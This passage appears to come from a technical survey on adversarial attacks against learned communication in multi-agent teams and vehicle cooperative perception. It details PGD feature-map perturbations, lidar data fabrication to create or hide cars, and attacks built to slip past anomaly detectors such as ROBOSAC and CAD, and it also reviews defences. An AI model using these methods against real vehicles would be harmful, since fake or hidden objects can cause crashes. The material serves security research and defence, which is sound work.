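Yu and colleagues used two attack objectives to test the defence described earlier, in which agents give doubtful messages less weight. The first lowers the probability of the best action, as the plain objective does, but sums it over all agents that receive the message. The second maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the receivers' action probabilities have moved from their original values.

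Neither objective accounts for how much worse one action is than another. If an agent is equally likely to take either of two equally good routes, a message that shifts the odds to 90:10 produces a KL divergence of 0.37 but does no harm. The defence has the same limitation, because Yu and colleagues train it to treat a message as reliable only if the message favours the best action. A message that favours a nearly equal alternative therefore counts as unreliable.

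Their attacker also leaves its timing to chance. It alters each message with a fixed probability, so it sometimes hits a critical step. It does not seek out harmless moments, unlike Standen and colleagues' attacker, which did so with the plain objective in the big junction. One of the attacks moves every number in a learned message by 1, a large change given that the numbers lie between −1 and 1. Another draws ten random messages and sends the most damaging one, which needs no gradient.

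Gaussian noise was the weakest attack Yu and colleagues tested. They use the damage it does to an undefended team to gauge how much communication matters in a task. This measure may be unreliable, since Wu and colleagues' predators tolerated random bit flips but not chosen ones. A defence that does well against these attack objectives could still fail against an attacker that waits for a moment when one wrong action causes a crash.

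### Finding the channels a team depends on

An attacker can also learn from the team's reward which channels matter. DMAC, a 2025 method by Ma, Wang and colleagues, trains an adversary to find and block the channels a team relies on most. The team then trains against this adversary, which forces it to find other ways to pass on information. This addresses a weakness of teams that send most of their useful communication through a few channels, where losing one can make the whole team fail.

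This approach measures a channel's effect on the task, whereas a gradient shows only how strongly a small change in a message would affect the receiver at that moment. A channel can be vital even if small changes to its messages have no effect, as with a widely spaced code. Blocking the channel would reveal its importance. However, the adversary has to train on the team it attacks, which Standen and colleagues' method avoids.

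Spreading communication over more channels works only if several agents have the necessary information. In StarCraft, for example, retraining could not remove the fighters' dependence on the scout. Learning to cope with blocked messages also does not necessarily teach a team to doubt false ones.

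## Altered feature maps in vehicle-to-vehicle perception

Cars with laser scanners (lidar) can send each other messages far larger than two numbers or 16 bits. In *cooperative perception*, a vehicle detects objects using data from other vehicles as well as its own, so it can find a pedestrian behind a parked van if another car has a clear view. The networks that do this learn from labelled scenes instead of reward, but the attack has the same form as before.

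### From a laser scan to a fused map

Vehicles can combine their data as raw scans (early fusion), as feature maps (intermediate fusion) or as finished detections (late fusion). A *feature map* is the grid of numbers inside a neural network that encodes what a sensor saw. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) calls intermediate fusion the dominant approach. An influential early system is V2VNet, which Wang, Manivasagam and colleagues (2020), in *V2VNet*, built in five steps:

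1. **Encode.** Each vehicle divides its last five lidar sweeps into 15.6-centimetre blocks and passes them through convolutional layers. The result is a map of the scene from above, in which each cell covers about 62 centimetres square and holds many numbers.
2. **Share.** The vehicle compresses this map and broadcasts it to others within 70 metres.
3. **Align.** The receiver unpacks each map, corrects for the delay, and rotates and shifts the map to fit its own position. It masks out areas where the two views do not overlap.
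4. **Combine.** A small network processes each aligned map together with the receiver's own. The receiver averages the results and uses them to update its map, then repeats the exchange internally for a few rounds.
5. **Detect.** The final layers turn the combined map into boxes around vehicles, each with a position, size, heading and confidence.

The usual score for detection is *average precision* (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box reaches a threshold, usually 0.5 or 0.7. Overlap is measured as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

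On simulated lidar scans of recorded traffic, a vehicle using only its own sensors had an average precision (AP) of 68.5 at the 0.7 threshold. V2VNet reached 89.9, slightly more than early fusion (88.5) and late fusion (86.3). Sharing raised AP by more than 60 points for objects that returned at most six laser points to the receiver. The receiver has almost no evidence of its own for checking messages about these objects.

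### A change of at most 0.1 in each number

*Adversarial Attacks on Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) was the first full study of attacks on shared feature maps, which it tested on V2VNet. Its scores are out of date because fusion models and attacks have changed, but later studies still build on its method.

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to one vehicle's map $m$ before the receiver combines it with the others. Each number may change by at most 0.1:

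$$m' = m + \delta, \qquad |\delta_k| \le 0.1 \ \text{ for every } k.$$

The loss covers two kinds of error. If $p_b$ is the detector's confidence that box $b$ contains an object, the attacker minimises, in simplified form,

$$L = -\sum_{b \in \text{objects}} \log(1-p_b) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{b \in \text{background}} \log(1-p_b).$$

Lowering the confidence of real objects reduces the left-hand sum, and raising the confidence of empty boxes reduces the right-hand one. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two sums. Every step from the message to the boxes is differentiable, so a white-box attacker can use projected gradient descent (PGD), as in the attacks on reinforcement-learning teams.

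With two vehicles, one of them malicious, AP fell from 82.19 to 7.55. Random noise of the same size had no effect.

A feature map contains so many numbers that small changes can add up. At V2VNet's resolution, an area of 200 by 80 metres has about 41,000 cells. Suppose the score of one box depends on 1,000 of the numbers, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 (invented figures). If an attacker moves every number by 0.1 in the harmful direction, the score changes by $1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 1$. Random changes between −0.1 and 0.1 mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.02. A small limit on the change to each number therefore still lets an attacker shift the score much more than noise typically would.

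### How honest vehicles dilute the attack

If a receiver averages two maps and one changes by 0.1, the average changes by 0.05. With six maps, it changes by only 0.017. The table shows this calculation alongside Tu and colleagues' results.

| Vehicles | Attackers | Largest shift in a plain average | AP without attack | AP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.050 | 82.19 | 7.55 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.025 | 89.93 | 52.31 |
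| 6 | 1 | 0.017 | 92.94 | 76.18 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.075 | 89.93 | 12.07 |

Three cooperating attackers can push the average in the same direction, which undoes the dilution. Three attackers among four vehicles can move the average further than one attacker among two, yet the team of four kept a slightly higher AP. The shift in the average does not fully explain the AP, because the team of four also started with better information and the network that processes the maps is not linear.

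V2VNet averages its neighbours' contributions only where their views overlap with the receiver's, rather than over the whole scene. In a spot that only the attacker and the receiver can see, a team of six therefore dilutes the attack no more than a team of two. A single AP score for the whole scene doesn't show this, because it combines well-covered areas with areas that depend on one sender.

By a rough comparison, the attack left the teams of two and four worse off than a vehicle using only its own sensors, while the team of six, at 76.18, still seemed to benefit from sharing. Tu and colleagues' main text gives no score for a vehicle on its own. The nearest substitute is the 68.5 from the original V2VNet experiments, which used different test frames.

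### Other ways of combining maps

*All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing baseline, a single vehicle without communication. Yu, Wu and colleagues attacked two of five vehicles on V2X-Sim, a simulated dataset, using several kinds of fusion. Their attacks were PGD, the closely related basic iterative method (BIM), and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for a damaging change while keeping it small. The single vehicle scored 56.35. All scores use the 0.5 overlap threshold.

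| How the receiver combines maps | No attack | PGD | BIM | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 79.57 | 16.51 | 13.67 | 7.51 |
| Largest value in each position | 78.62 | 27.16 | 33.54 | 25.99 |
| Sum | 77.88 | 13.65 | 4.56 | 8.52 |
| V2VNet | 80.73 | 17.02 | 13.51 | 10.68 |
| DiscoNet (learned weights) | 80.52 | 20.97 | 21.02 | 14.90 |

All fifteen attacked scores are far below 56.35, so the altered maps did more than cancel the benefit of sharing. Taking the largest value withstood the attacks best, probably because an attacker can raise a value but can't pull it below the one an honest vehicle reports. Summing, which doesn't dilute the attacker's values, produced the lowest score in the table.

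These figures may overstate what messages alone can do. In Yu, Wu and colleagues' threat model, the receiver can be one of the compromised vehicles, so some of the damage may come from changes to its own feature map rather than to the messages it received.

Real fleets will also mix sensors and software from different makers. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on five systems that translate one vehicle's features into a form another can use, and on V2VAM, in which all the vehicles use the same lidar network. One attack runs 500 gradient steps for every frame, using the true positions of the objects. The other, HetPoison, uses a network trained in advance to generate the whole perturbation in one pass.

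The next table gives their results on a simulated dataset at a 0.5 overlap threshold, with scores rescaled to 0–100. The attacker tries only to hide objects.

| System | No attack | Random noise | Search on each frame | HetPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEAL | 86.6 | 74.4 | 27.7 | 20.0 |
| STAMP | 89.9 | 71.6 | 13.6 | 6.3 |
| CodeFilling | 87.6 | 87.3 | 80.0 | 70.9 |
| GenComm | 88.0 | 87.7 | 36.9 | 76.8 |
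| UniTrans | 88.2 | 86.6 | 6.2 | 12.8 |
| V2VAM | 95.7 | 94.6 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

Tu and colleagues use a fixed limit of 0.1, but here the attacker may change each number by as much as the receiver's own value in the same position, or by the average size of the receiver's values if that is larger. Such changes are not always small. Random noise within this limit lowers HEAL's score by 12 points and STAMP's by 18. With a limit 1.5 times as large, noise lowers the scores to 40.0 and 34.2, so results at that limit are weak evidence about subtle perturbations.

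### Why a standard attack can make a detector look safe

The gradient search used by earlier studies, with 50 steps of one fixed size, reduced HEAL only to 82.2, a smaller drop than random noise caused. A tester who stopped after this search would have called the system robust.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trace the failure to two causes. First, the attack set its step size from the average limit, which is low because most numbers in these maps are zero background. The steps were therefore far too small in the few cells where objects are. Second, HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling make each prediction from a single cell of the combined map, and the loss includes only the boxes assigned to real objects, so its gradient is zero for more than 99% of the attacker's numbers. The attack suppresses the box at the centre of a car, but a neighbouring cell still predicts a box that overlaps the car well enough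 to count as a detection.

HetPoison also writes to the surrounding cells. When Wang, Liu and colleagues erased those parts of its perturbation, the loss stayed the same but HEAL's AP rose from 20.1 to 32.6. Fitting the same kind of network from scratch for each frame gave an AP of 21.7, so most of the advantage comes from changing a whole neighbourhood rather than from training on many scenes.

Tu and colleagues' loss also acts on background boxes, so its gradient should be spread more widely. This comparison included only losses that hide objects.

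GenComm and UniTrans process the received message with networks that mix information between cells, so the gradient reaches every number in the message, and searching for a perturbation on each frame does more damage than HetPoison. GenComm also regenerates the feature map using new random noise each time, and a perturbation produced in a single pass does not adapt to that noise.

CodeFilling withstood the attacks best. Its senders replace each cell's numbers with the index of the closest entry in a shared codebook, much like rounding a RIAL message to the nearest valid symbol, so small changes disappear. The search on each frame changed 14% of the indices, about as many as random noise did, while HetPoison changed 73%.

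Standen and colleagues left open what happens if an attacker swaps one valid symbol for another. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested this by searching over all codebook entries for the attacker's active cells, with no limit on the size of the change. AP fell only to 68.6, whereas HEAL's AP had fallen to 20.0 with the same sensors and fusion method. So a codebook can protect a receiver even from valid but false symbols.

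They describe 68.6 as the most damage an attack can do through the channel, but in their own results HetPoison brought CodeFilling lower, to 64.6, with the larger limit. The search may have missed better choices, or leaving the inactive cells alone may have made it less effective.

The protection also depends on the rounding. Wang, Liu and colleagues took a perturbation made for HEAL and added it after the rounding step, so the receiver processed numbers outside the codebook, and AP fell to 38.7.

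### A useless sender that can still do harm

Hu, Fang and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* that most evaluations in this field still rely on simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests. Wang, Liu and colleagues repeated their attacks on V2X-Real, a set of real-world recordings from two connected vehicles and two roadside units, but they altered the messages offline.

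They also ran a control that most message-attack studies lack, replacing the attacker's map with zeros to measure how much its honest message had contributed. In the set-up with two types of lidar, removing the message lowered HEAL's AP for vehicles from 74.4 to 74.3 and left STAMP's at 72.0. The HetPoison attack cut these scores to 29.0 and 34.0, respectively.

The loss therefore came almost entirely from the false content, and the receiver would have done better to ignore that sender. The sender added almost nothing to detection, yet the fusion network gave it enough influence to more than halve the score. A message's influence can thus be far greater than its value, and measuring how much a team loses when a sender goes silent would not reveal this danger.

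A false map can also override what the receiver's own sensors detect. In the simulated tests, HetPoison hid 39% (HEAL) and 51% (STAMP) of the objects that only the receiver's lidar had picked up. Altered messages similarly led the predators in Wu and colleagues' study to ignore prey in plain view.

### Attacking an unknown network in real time

The strongest results so far assume that the attacker knows the victim's network. Tu and colleagues also generated perturbations with a surrogate model trained separately from the victim. With two vehicles, these perturbations lowered AP by less than a point, to 81.31.

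The surrogate works poorly because separately trained networks learn to represent features differently. A pattern that represents a car in one network's feature map may represent nothing in another's. Camera images have less of this problem because both networks start from the same kind of pixels. Tu and colleagues therefore used domain adaptation, training the surrogate so that its feature maps followed the same statistical distribution as the victim's. This lowered AP to 72.45, still above the single-vehicle baseline of roughly 68.5. The white-box attack lowered AP much further, to 7.55.

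Wang, Liu and colleagues found that some newer systems are much easier to attack this way. A HetPoison network trained on HEAL cut STAMP's score to 7.2, close to the 6.3 reached by a network trained on STAMP itself. Attacking HEAL with a network trained on STAMP worked just as well. Neither attack needed an extra step to match the features. But both systems are already sensitive to random noise at this limit, which probably makes the transfer easier.

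The older finding largely holds elsewhere. Attacks trained on other systems never brought CodeFilling below 84.7 and left UniTrans between 56.4 and 80.0, while the attack trained on UniTrans itself reduced it to 12.8. Among three lidar-only systems, an attack made for V2VAM lowered the others by only two or three points, although one made for AttFuse cut V2VAM from 95.7 to 39.4. A mixed fleet may therefore offer some protection, but an operator would have to test each pair of systems to know.

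Lidar typically produces ten scans a second, so an attacker also has only 100 milliseconds to alter each message. Tu and colleagues started from the previous frame's perturbation, after which one update per frame was enough. A car travelling at 15 metres a second moves 1.5 metres between scans, or about two and a half cells of the feature map, so the old perturbation is a good starting point.

On an embedded computer, HetPoison takes about 2 milliseconds per frame for the five mixed-sensor systems, while the 500-step search takes 2.3 to 28.6 seconds. The search starts from scratch on every frame, so the speed-up of 1,200 to 14,000 times overstates HetPoison's advantage. Tu and colleagues' shortcut would be a fairer comparison. A single gradient step took 6 to 81 milliseconds, depending on the system.

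HetPoison also loses little effectiveness when its information is stale. When it computed the perturbation from one frame and applied it to the next, HEAL's AP under attack rose by less than one point, compared with almost ten for a 50-step search.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call the attack "strictly black-box" at run time because it needs no labels, gradients or queries at that stage. For the main results, however, they first trained it against a frozen copy of the victim's own network, so the attacker needs white-box access during training.

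### Training on altered messages

The standard reply to a known attack is *adversarial training*. At each training step, the defender computes a damaging perturbation against the current detector and then teaches the detector to find the right objects anyway. With $\theta$ as the detector's weights and $L_{det}$ as its ordinary detection error, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_k| \le \epsilon} L_{det}(\theta,\, m+\delta)\Big].$$

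In Tu and colleagues' experiments, this method restored AP under attack to 83.44, about the level of an unattacked pair of vehicles. It works at the receiver and does not require identifying which sender is malicious.

Adversarial training works only if the defender knows the type of attack in advance, because the inner maximisation has to assume a limit on the changes, the attacker's goal and the number of corrupted senders. If a detector is trained on changes of at most 0.1, its training doesn't include changes that double a value, which HetPoison may make. Yuan and colleagues found a similar weakness in reinforcement-learning teams, where training against one attacker sometimes gave little protection from others. Yu, Wu and colleagues also object that adversarial training takes a lot of computation.

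Another approach is to look for disagreement, whatever attack caused it. *Among Us* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROBOSAC, a defence designed for unseen attackers. It compares what the receiver detects alone with what it detects together with random groups of teammates. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested ROBOSAC against HetPoison. With the defence, the attack hid 26% of detected objects on HEAL, down from 76%, and 15% on STAMP, down from 91%. It still hid 86% of the objects that only the other vehicles could see on HEAL and 98% on STAMP, because the receiver had no detections of its own to compare them with.

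Yu, Wu and colleagues compare detections over time instead of relying on the receiver's own view. Detections in consecutive frames normally have a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, but under attack it rarely exceeds 0.3. Their defence splits the vehicles into two groups, compares each group's detections with the last trusted frame, and gradually identifies which vehicles are corrupting their group's detections. Under the three attacks, V2VNet's AP at the 0.5 threshold recovered to between 68.8 and 71.9, compared with 56.35 for a single vehicle and the original 80.73. The method assumes that the first frame is correct, so an attacker who is already active when the vehicles connect could corrupt the reference.

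## False and missing objects in shared vehicle data

Tu and colleagues' attack causes many errors in what the victim detects, but the attacker cannot choose where they appear. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) reproduced the attack in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* and counted an average of 56.2 false objects and 3.6 missed ones per lidar scan. Many of the false cars were off the road or facing the wrong way, which a person or a simple check would notice. The attack produced a false object at a place chosen in advance in only 21.7% of cases and hid a real one there in 14.0%.

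Zhang and colleagues study an attacker that wants to make one object appear or vanish at one place. A false car in the road ahead can make the victim brake hard, and a hidden one can lead to a collision. The attacker sends malicious data from a connected vehicle whose sensors and software it controls. It knows the detection network because its own vehicle runs a copy. It cannot break the encryption or change what other vehicles send.

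### What a valid certificate proves

Connected vehicles sign their messages, and receivers ignore any message without a valid certificate. According to the US Department of Transportation factsheet *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Security*, this lets users trust that a message comes from a legitimate source. A separate system checks message contents for anything abnormal. If a device misbehaves too often, it goes on a revocation list and other vehicles ignore it.

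European standards make the same distinction. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) defines a misbehaving entity as a station that sends false or misleading messages "using valid certificates", either because of a fault or on purpose. The certificate proves that the sender is a trusted station with permission to send that type of message, but not that a car described in the message exists. In *V2X Misbehavior and Collective Perception Service*, Ansari, Monteuuis and colleagues (2021) call such content "authenticated-but-wrong data" and give a bogus object as one example.

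Certificates keep out only attackers without keys, as van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues (2016) point out, and this attacker has a genuine key. Secure hardware could stop a vehicle's owner from tampering with its perception software, but Zhang and colleagues consider such hardware hard to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from measurements such as timing or power use.

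Revocation is too slow to prevent the first accident, because a false car needs to last only a few seconds to cause one. Under the ETSI standard, a vehicle uploads its report when it has a connection, and an authority investigates. The vehicle does not wait for a decision. The standard's formats for reporting particular message types cover vehicles' own status and event warnings, but not the objects or feature maps that vehicles share in cooperative perception.

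### Points, features and boxes

In **early fusion**, the vehicles pool their raw lidar points and run the detector on the combined points. To add a fake car, the attacker works out where its own laser beams would have hit a car at the chosen spot and reports those points. Each beam has a fixed direction and returns one point, so the attacker can only move a point nearer or farther along its beam. Few beams cross a distant target, so the attacker has few points to move there.

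Hiding a car is harder because the honest vehicles' points on it remain in the shared data. When the attacker replaced its own points on the car with points on the road, the detector missed the car in only 5.3% of cases. The attack worked much better when the attacker added points that covered the car with a false shape the detector does not recognise as a vehicle.

In **intermediate fusion**, false lidar points are a poor attack by themselves, because the features from honest vehicles outweigh them. Passing a false car through the attacker's network produced a detection in 36.3% of cases. The attacker therefore uses these features only as a starting point and improves them with the victim's gradient. If $p_b$ is the detector's confidence in box $b$, and $z$ is the target area, the attacker minimises

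$$L_{appear} = \sum_b \operatorname{IoU}(b,z)\,\log(1-p_b) \quad \text{or} \quad L_{vanish} = -L_{appear}.$$

Only boxes that overlap the target count toward Zhang and colleagues' loss, whereas Tu and colleagues' loss covers the whole scene. The attacker also changes only the features in a 5-metre square around the target. These changes can be large, because Zhang and colleagues require only that each number stay within its normal range. They argue that nobody can read a feature map well enough to notice.

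In **late fusion**, the vehicles share finished bounding boxes, so the attacker only has to add a false one to its list. It can also leave out a real one, but the receiver still gets a box for that object from any other vehicle that sees it.

Zhang and colleagues tried each attack on 300 simulated cases with three to five connected vehicles, one of them malicious. The target was always within 30 metres of the victim.

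| Fusion | What the attacker alters | False object appeared | Real object vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Intermediate | Feature map | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Late | List of boxes | 98.7% | 0.3% |

The paper's summary figure of "over 86%" covers only the first two rows. Leaving a box out of the list worked in one of the 300 cases.

The test for a false object is lenient because it counts any overlap between a detected box and the target area as a success. The average overlap was 0.55 for early fusion and 0.46 for intermediate fusion, so some boxes would fail the usual 0.5 threshold. The detector's average confidence was 0.38 for early fusion and 0.71 for intermediate fusion, and driving software might discard some of the weaker detections.

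The test for hiding an object is strict, because no box may overlap the target at all. The crudest attempts to hide these objects succeeded in only about 4% to 5% of cases, so the detectors rarely missed them by accident. The 99.3% figure is less certain than it looks, because an appendix gives 93.0% for what appears to be the same attack and doesn't explain the difference.

The attacks had little effect on detection outside the target area, where average precision fell by at most 3.9 points, compared with more than 60 for the attack by Tu and colleagues. An operator who watched only the overall detection score could easily miss a false car in the victim's lane.

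Honest vehicles near the target partly protected early fusion. The attacker succeeded in adding a false car 97.0% of the time when it was within 10 metres of the spot and every honest vehicle was farther away, but 70.2% of the time when the positions were reversed. Hiding an object through the feature map worked at least 97.9% of the time at every combination of distances. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, extra honest vehicles weakened the attack considerably, but the attacker could change each number by only 0.1.

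The attacks on intermediate fusion were about as effective against V2VNet and another fusion network, but hiding objects from FPV-RCNN was hard. FPV-RCNN combines proposed boxes in a second stage, much as late fusion does, so a designer worried mainly about hidden objects might prefer late fusion. In the original V2VNet tests, late fusion was only slightly less accurate than sharing features. It does not fully prevent hiding, however, because *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* notes that a false box beside the true one can replace it when the receiver discards duplicates.

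### Preparing each message one scan ahead

The attacker has to keep up with a new lidar scan every 100 milliseconds. It also has to finish its altered data before it can see the victim's current scan, or perhaps anyone else's. Zhang and colleagues criticise Tu and colleagues for assuming that the attacker already has all this data.

The attacker prepares the false data from the previous scan, then moves it to where the target should be in the next one. Using the previous scan did not weaken the early-fusion attack, which added false objects in 86.0% of cases, compared with 83.7% with the current scan.

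The feature attack has time for only one gradient step per scan. When it started afresh on each scan, it added a false object in 68.0% of cases. Starting from the previous scan's perturbation, as Tu and colleagues did, raised this to 90.0%. This lets the attacker spread several gradient steps over several scans, as long as it can follow the target.

On an in-vehicle computer, preparing false lidar points took under 60 milliseconds and the whole feature attack took 89, including 67 for the gradient step. Zhang and colleagues say the optimisation must fit within one scan period along with two transmissions, in which the attacker receives the other vehicles' features and sends the altered map. A 67-millisecond step leaves about 16 milliseconds for each transmission. The attack is feasible, but a slower network or computer could make it miss its deadline.

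Real networks also lose messages. When Zhang and colleagues dropped 10% of them at random, attack success rates fell by 10 to 20 percentage points but stayed above 60%. About 10 points of that decrease came from the attacker's messages failing to arrive. Small errors in timing and position made almost no difference.

### Tests on recorded drives

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on real sensor data by driving three connected cars around Mcity, a mock town at the University of Michigan. They recorded eight five-second scenes at junctions and a parking place. They then altered the recordings to simulate an attacker who adds a false car in four scenes and hides a real one in the other four. They fed the results to Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, so no physical car braked or crashed because of the attacks.

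| Attack | Scans with the false object | Scans with the real object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Altered lidar points | 87% | 79% |
| Altered feature maps | 92% | 95% |

In one scene, the victim is turning right on a green light while the attacker waits on another road more than 30 metres away, too far to place convincing lidar points directly in front of the victim. The attacker instead creates a fake moving car whose path crosses the victim's, and Apollo stops to give way to it, although the car appears in only 76% of the scans. With feature maps, the attacker can put an obstacle directly in front of the victim, and succeeds in 92% of the scans.

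In another scene, the victim pulls out of a parking place as a car approaches from behind. The false lidar points hide that car in the first 45 scans but not in the last 5, which leaves the victim half a second to react. Apollo reports a collision.

Every attack had its intended effect, such as a stop or a collision. These results show that altered sensor data can lead real driving software to make a dangerous decision, even when some scans contain no errors. They are weaker evidence about what would happen next, because the recorded data does not change when the software brakes. The researchers also arranged all eight scenes to suit the attack. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, which shares two authors with this study, likewise criticises earlier work for using manually constructed scenarios.

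### Comparing free and occupied space

Checking each message for physical plausibility does not stop this attacker. Zhang and colleagues tested CARLO, a detector for attacks that shine false laser pulses at a single car's lidar. It caught 77.7% of their false point clouds, with 3.9% false alarms, because some of the beams seemed to pass through solid surfaces. When the attacker avoided such beams, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attacker could still add a false car in about 70% of cases.

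Their own defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), compares what different vehicles see. Each vehicle divides the road around it into free, occupied and unknown areas. An area is free if the vehicle's lidar reaches the ground there without hitting anything, occupied if it contains a cluster of lidar points above the ground, and unknown if it is hidden or more than 50 metres away. The vehicle broadcasts this map, which is about 10 kilobytes, and each object's speed so that receivers can correct for delays.

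The receiver merges the maps and compares them with the boxes that its detector found in the shared data. Let $F$ be the area that the merged map marks as free, $O$ the occupied area, and $B$ the area inside the detected boxes. CAD looks for

$$B \cap F \quad \text{(a detected object on empty road)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad O \setminus B \quad \text{(something on the road that the detector missed)}.$$

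It raises an alarm if either area is larger than a threshold, which allows for small errors in the maps. A false car covers about 10 square metres and usually exceeds the threshold, but a small shift of a real car may not.

CAD works with any kind of fusion because it checks the result rather than the message. However convincing the attacker's lidar points or features are, the attack still has to produce a box where another vehicle sees empty road, or remove one where another vehicle sees an obstacle.

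The abstract reports that CAD detects 91.5% of attacks in simulation, with a false positive rate of 3%. The main results give lower detection rates, from 80.8% to 83.8% depending on the attack. These are shares of all attempted attacks, including failed ones that may have left nothing to detect, which probably explains the difference. If every alarm came from a successful attack, CAD detected 91.6% of the successful attacks on early and intermediate fusion, almost the same as the abstract's figure. On the same assumption, it detected 97% of the false cars made from lidar points but only 84% of the objects hidden through feature maps.

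The false positive rate was between 2.0% and 2.7% for four of the five attacks and 5.6% when the attacker hid objects with lidar points. More than 80% of false alarms were for places over 60 metres from any honest vehicle, where they matter less. False positive rates were higher for pedestrians, at about 14%, because pedestrians take up so little space that a small error in a map can look like an attack.

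CAD also depends on good timing. In one test where scans had a 50% chance of arriving 100 milliseconds late, it found about 60% of false objects (including ordinary detection errors), even with its correction for movement. With perfect timing, it found about 80%.

On the Mcity recordings, CAD had a true positive rate of 85.3% and a false positive rate of 2.6%. In the right-turn scene, the false car was in the victim's blind spot, but another car had a clear view of the empty road. CAD raised the alarm when the false car was 15 metres from the victim. In the parking scene, the victim's own lidar had picked up the approaching car even though the fused detector missed it, and the warning came 2.1 seconds before the collision. The average warning time across all eight scenes was 1.5 seconds.

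After an alarm, the vehicle must still decide how to respond. If it brakes as a precaution, an attacker who wanted to stop it has succeeded. If it ignores the disputed object and the alarm was false, it could drive into a real object. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CAD detects anomalies without necessarily resolving them, and their tests do not include a driving response.

### When no honest vehicle can contradict the attacker

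CAD needs at least one honest vehicle with a clear view of the disputed place. In the simulated scenes, which had at least three connected vehicles, the honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 metres of the victim and 95.6% within 30 metres. As long as few cars on the road can share data, a victim will often have only one partner, which may be the attacker.

Suppose these two vehicles are alone, and a parked van blocks part of the victim's view. If the attacker falsely reports a pedestrian behind the van, the victim cannot check the report and is worse off than it would be without messages. If the attacker leaves out a real pedestrian, the victim has only the information from its own sensors, so it mostly just loses the benefit of sharing, unless it drives faster because it expects a warning.

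A third vehicle with a clear view cannot always show the victim whether a reported car is real. The attacker also sends a map of free and occupied space, and it can mark its false car's location as occupied. If the third vehicle marks that location as free and the victim cannot see the location itself, CAD treats the area as unknown. The victim learns that the two maps disagree but not which one is false. In the right-turn scene, this could have cancelled out the honest car's evidence.

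The victim always trusts its own map, so an attacker that disputes everything can at worst reduce CAD to what the victim sees for itself. Zhang and colleagues measured this case:

| Attack | True positive rate, all maps | Victim's map only |
|---|---|---|
| False object, lidar points | 80.9% | 71.7% |
| False object, feature map | 80.1% | 70.4% |
| False object, list of boxes | 84.8% | 78.1% |
| Hidden object, lidar points | 38.0% | 24.0% |
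| Hidden object, feature map | 42.5% | 28.7% |

These rates also count ordinary detection errors anywhere in the scene, and the rates for hidden objects are low mainly because the detector misses many distant objects that no map covers. The drop from one column to the next is more informative. The drop is fairly small for false objects because the targets were close to the victim and usually in its view; the victim's own map does not help in a blind spot.

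Disputing so many areas would at least reveal that someone is lying, and contradicting the victim's own map would immediately identify the attacker. In other disputes, the vehicles could vote by majority on whom to distrust, but this works only if most of them are honest. For example, two attackers would outvote one honest witness. Adding a second attacker reduced CAD's true positive rate by an average of 5 percentage points.

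## Vehicle attacks that pass consistency checks and change driving

CAD compares the vehicles' maps of free and occupied road. An attacker can get past it by adding errors where no honest vehicle can see, or by making changes too small to trigger an alarm. Researchers built attacks of both kinds in 2025 and 2026, and one study followed the errors through a complete driving system.

### What the detectors compare

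Most other detectors look for senders whose messages produce unusual detections or features.

- **ROBOSAC** tries random subsets of senders until it finds one whose combined detections agree with what the receiver detects alone.
- **MADE** tests each sender on how well its detections match the receiver's, and on how well an autoencoder can reconstruct the difference its message makes.
- **CP-Guard** also samples subsets of senders, but needs no assumption about how many are malicious.

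LUCIA, the defence in *From Threat to Trust*, gives each sender a trust score based on how far its features are from the others'. It then gives senders with low scores less weight in the fusion.

These methods work best against widespread errors. Yu, Wu and colleagues measure the agreement between two lists of detections, $A$ and $B$, with $M$ matching boxes, as

$$\frac{M}{|A| + |B| - M}.$$

Suppose a scene contains 20 cars. Tu and colleagues' attack adds about 56 false objects, which lowers the agreement to $20/76 \approx 0.26$. One false car lowers it only to $20/21 \approx 0.95$. Honest detections from consecutive frames have an agreement of about 0.8, so a threshold strict enough to catch one false car would also reject honest data.

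Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several attacks and defences in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*. ROBOSAC and CP-Guard stopped every attack of Tu and colleagues' type, but only 12% and 18%, respectively, of the single false cars made with Zhang and colleagues' method. A targeted attack could therefore pass these two detectors without any special effort to evade them. CAD stopped 83.5% of the false cars.

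### Errors where the victim cannot check

Messages help a receiver most when they describe places it can't see, but it can't check those messages against its own view. *Pretend Benign* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker keeps its features close to honest ones where the victim sees well, so the detections still agree. It suppresses real objects for which the victim has only weak evidence, and adds false objects where the victim sees little or nothing.

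The attacker has white-box access to the victim's network. *Pretend Benign* tests the attack in its supplement on V2V4Real, a set of real-world recordings. The table gives average precision (AP) at an overlap threshold of 0.5, rescaled to 0–100, and the share of attacks that succeeded against each defence. FLD is a feature-level detector by the same researchers.

| Attack | AP, no defence | AP, ROBOSAC | AP, FLD | Success, ROBOSAC | Success, FLD |
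|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 55 | 55 | – | – |
| PGD | 9 | 49 | 49 | 0% | 0% |
| Tu and colleagues' attack | 7 | 49 | 49 | 0% | 0% |
| Pretend Benign | 15 | 15 | 22 | 98% | 83% |

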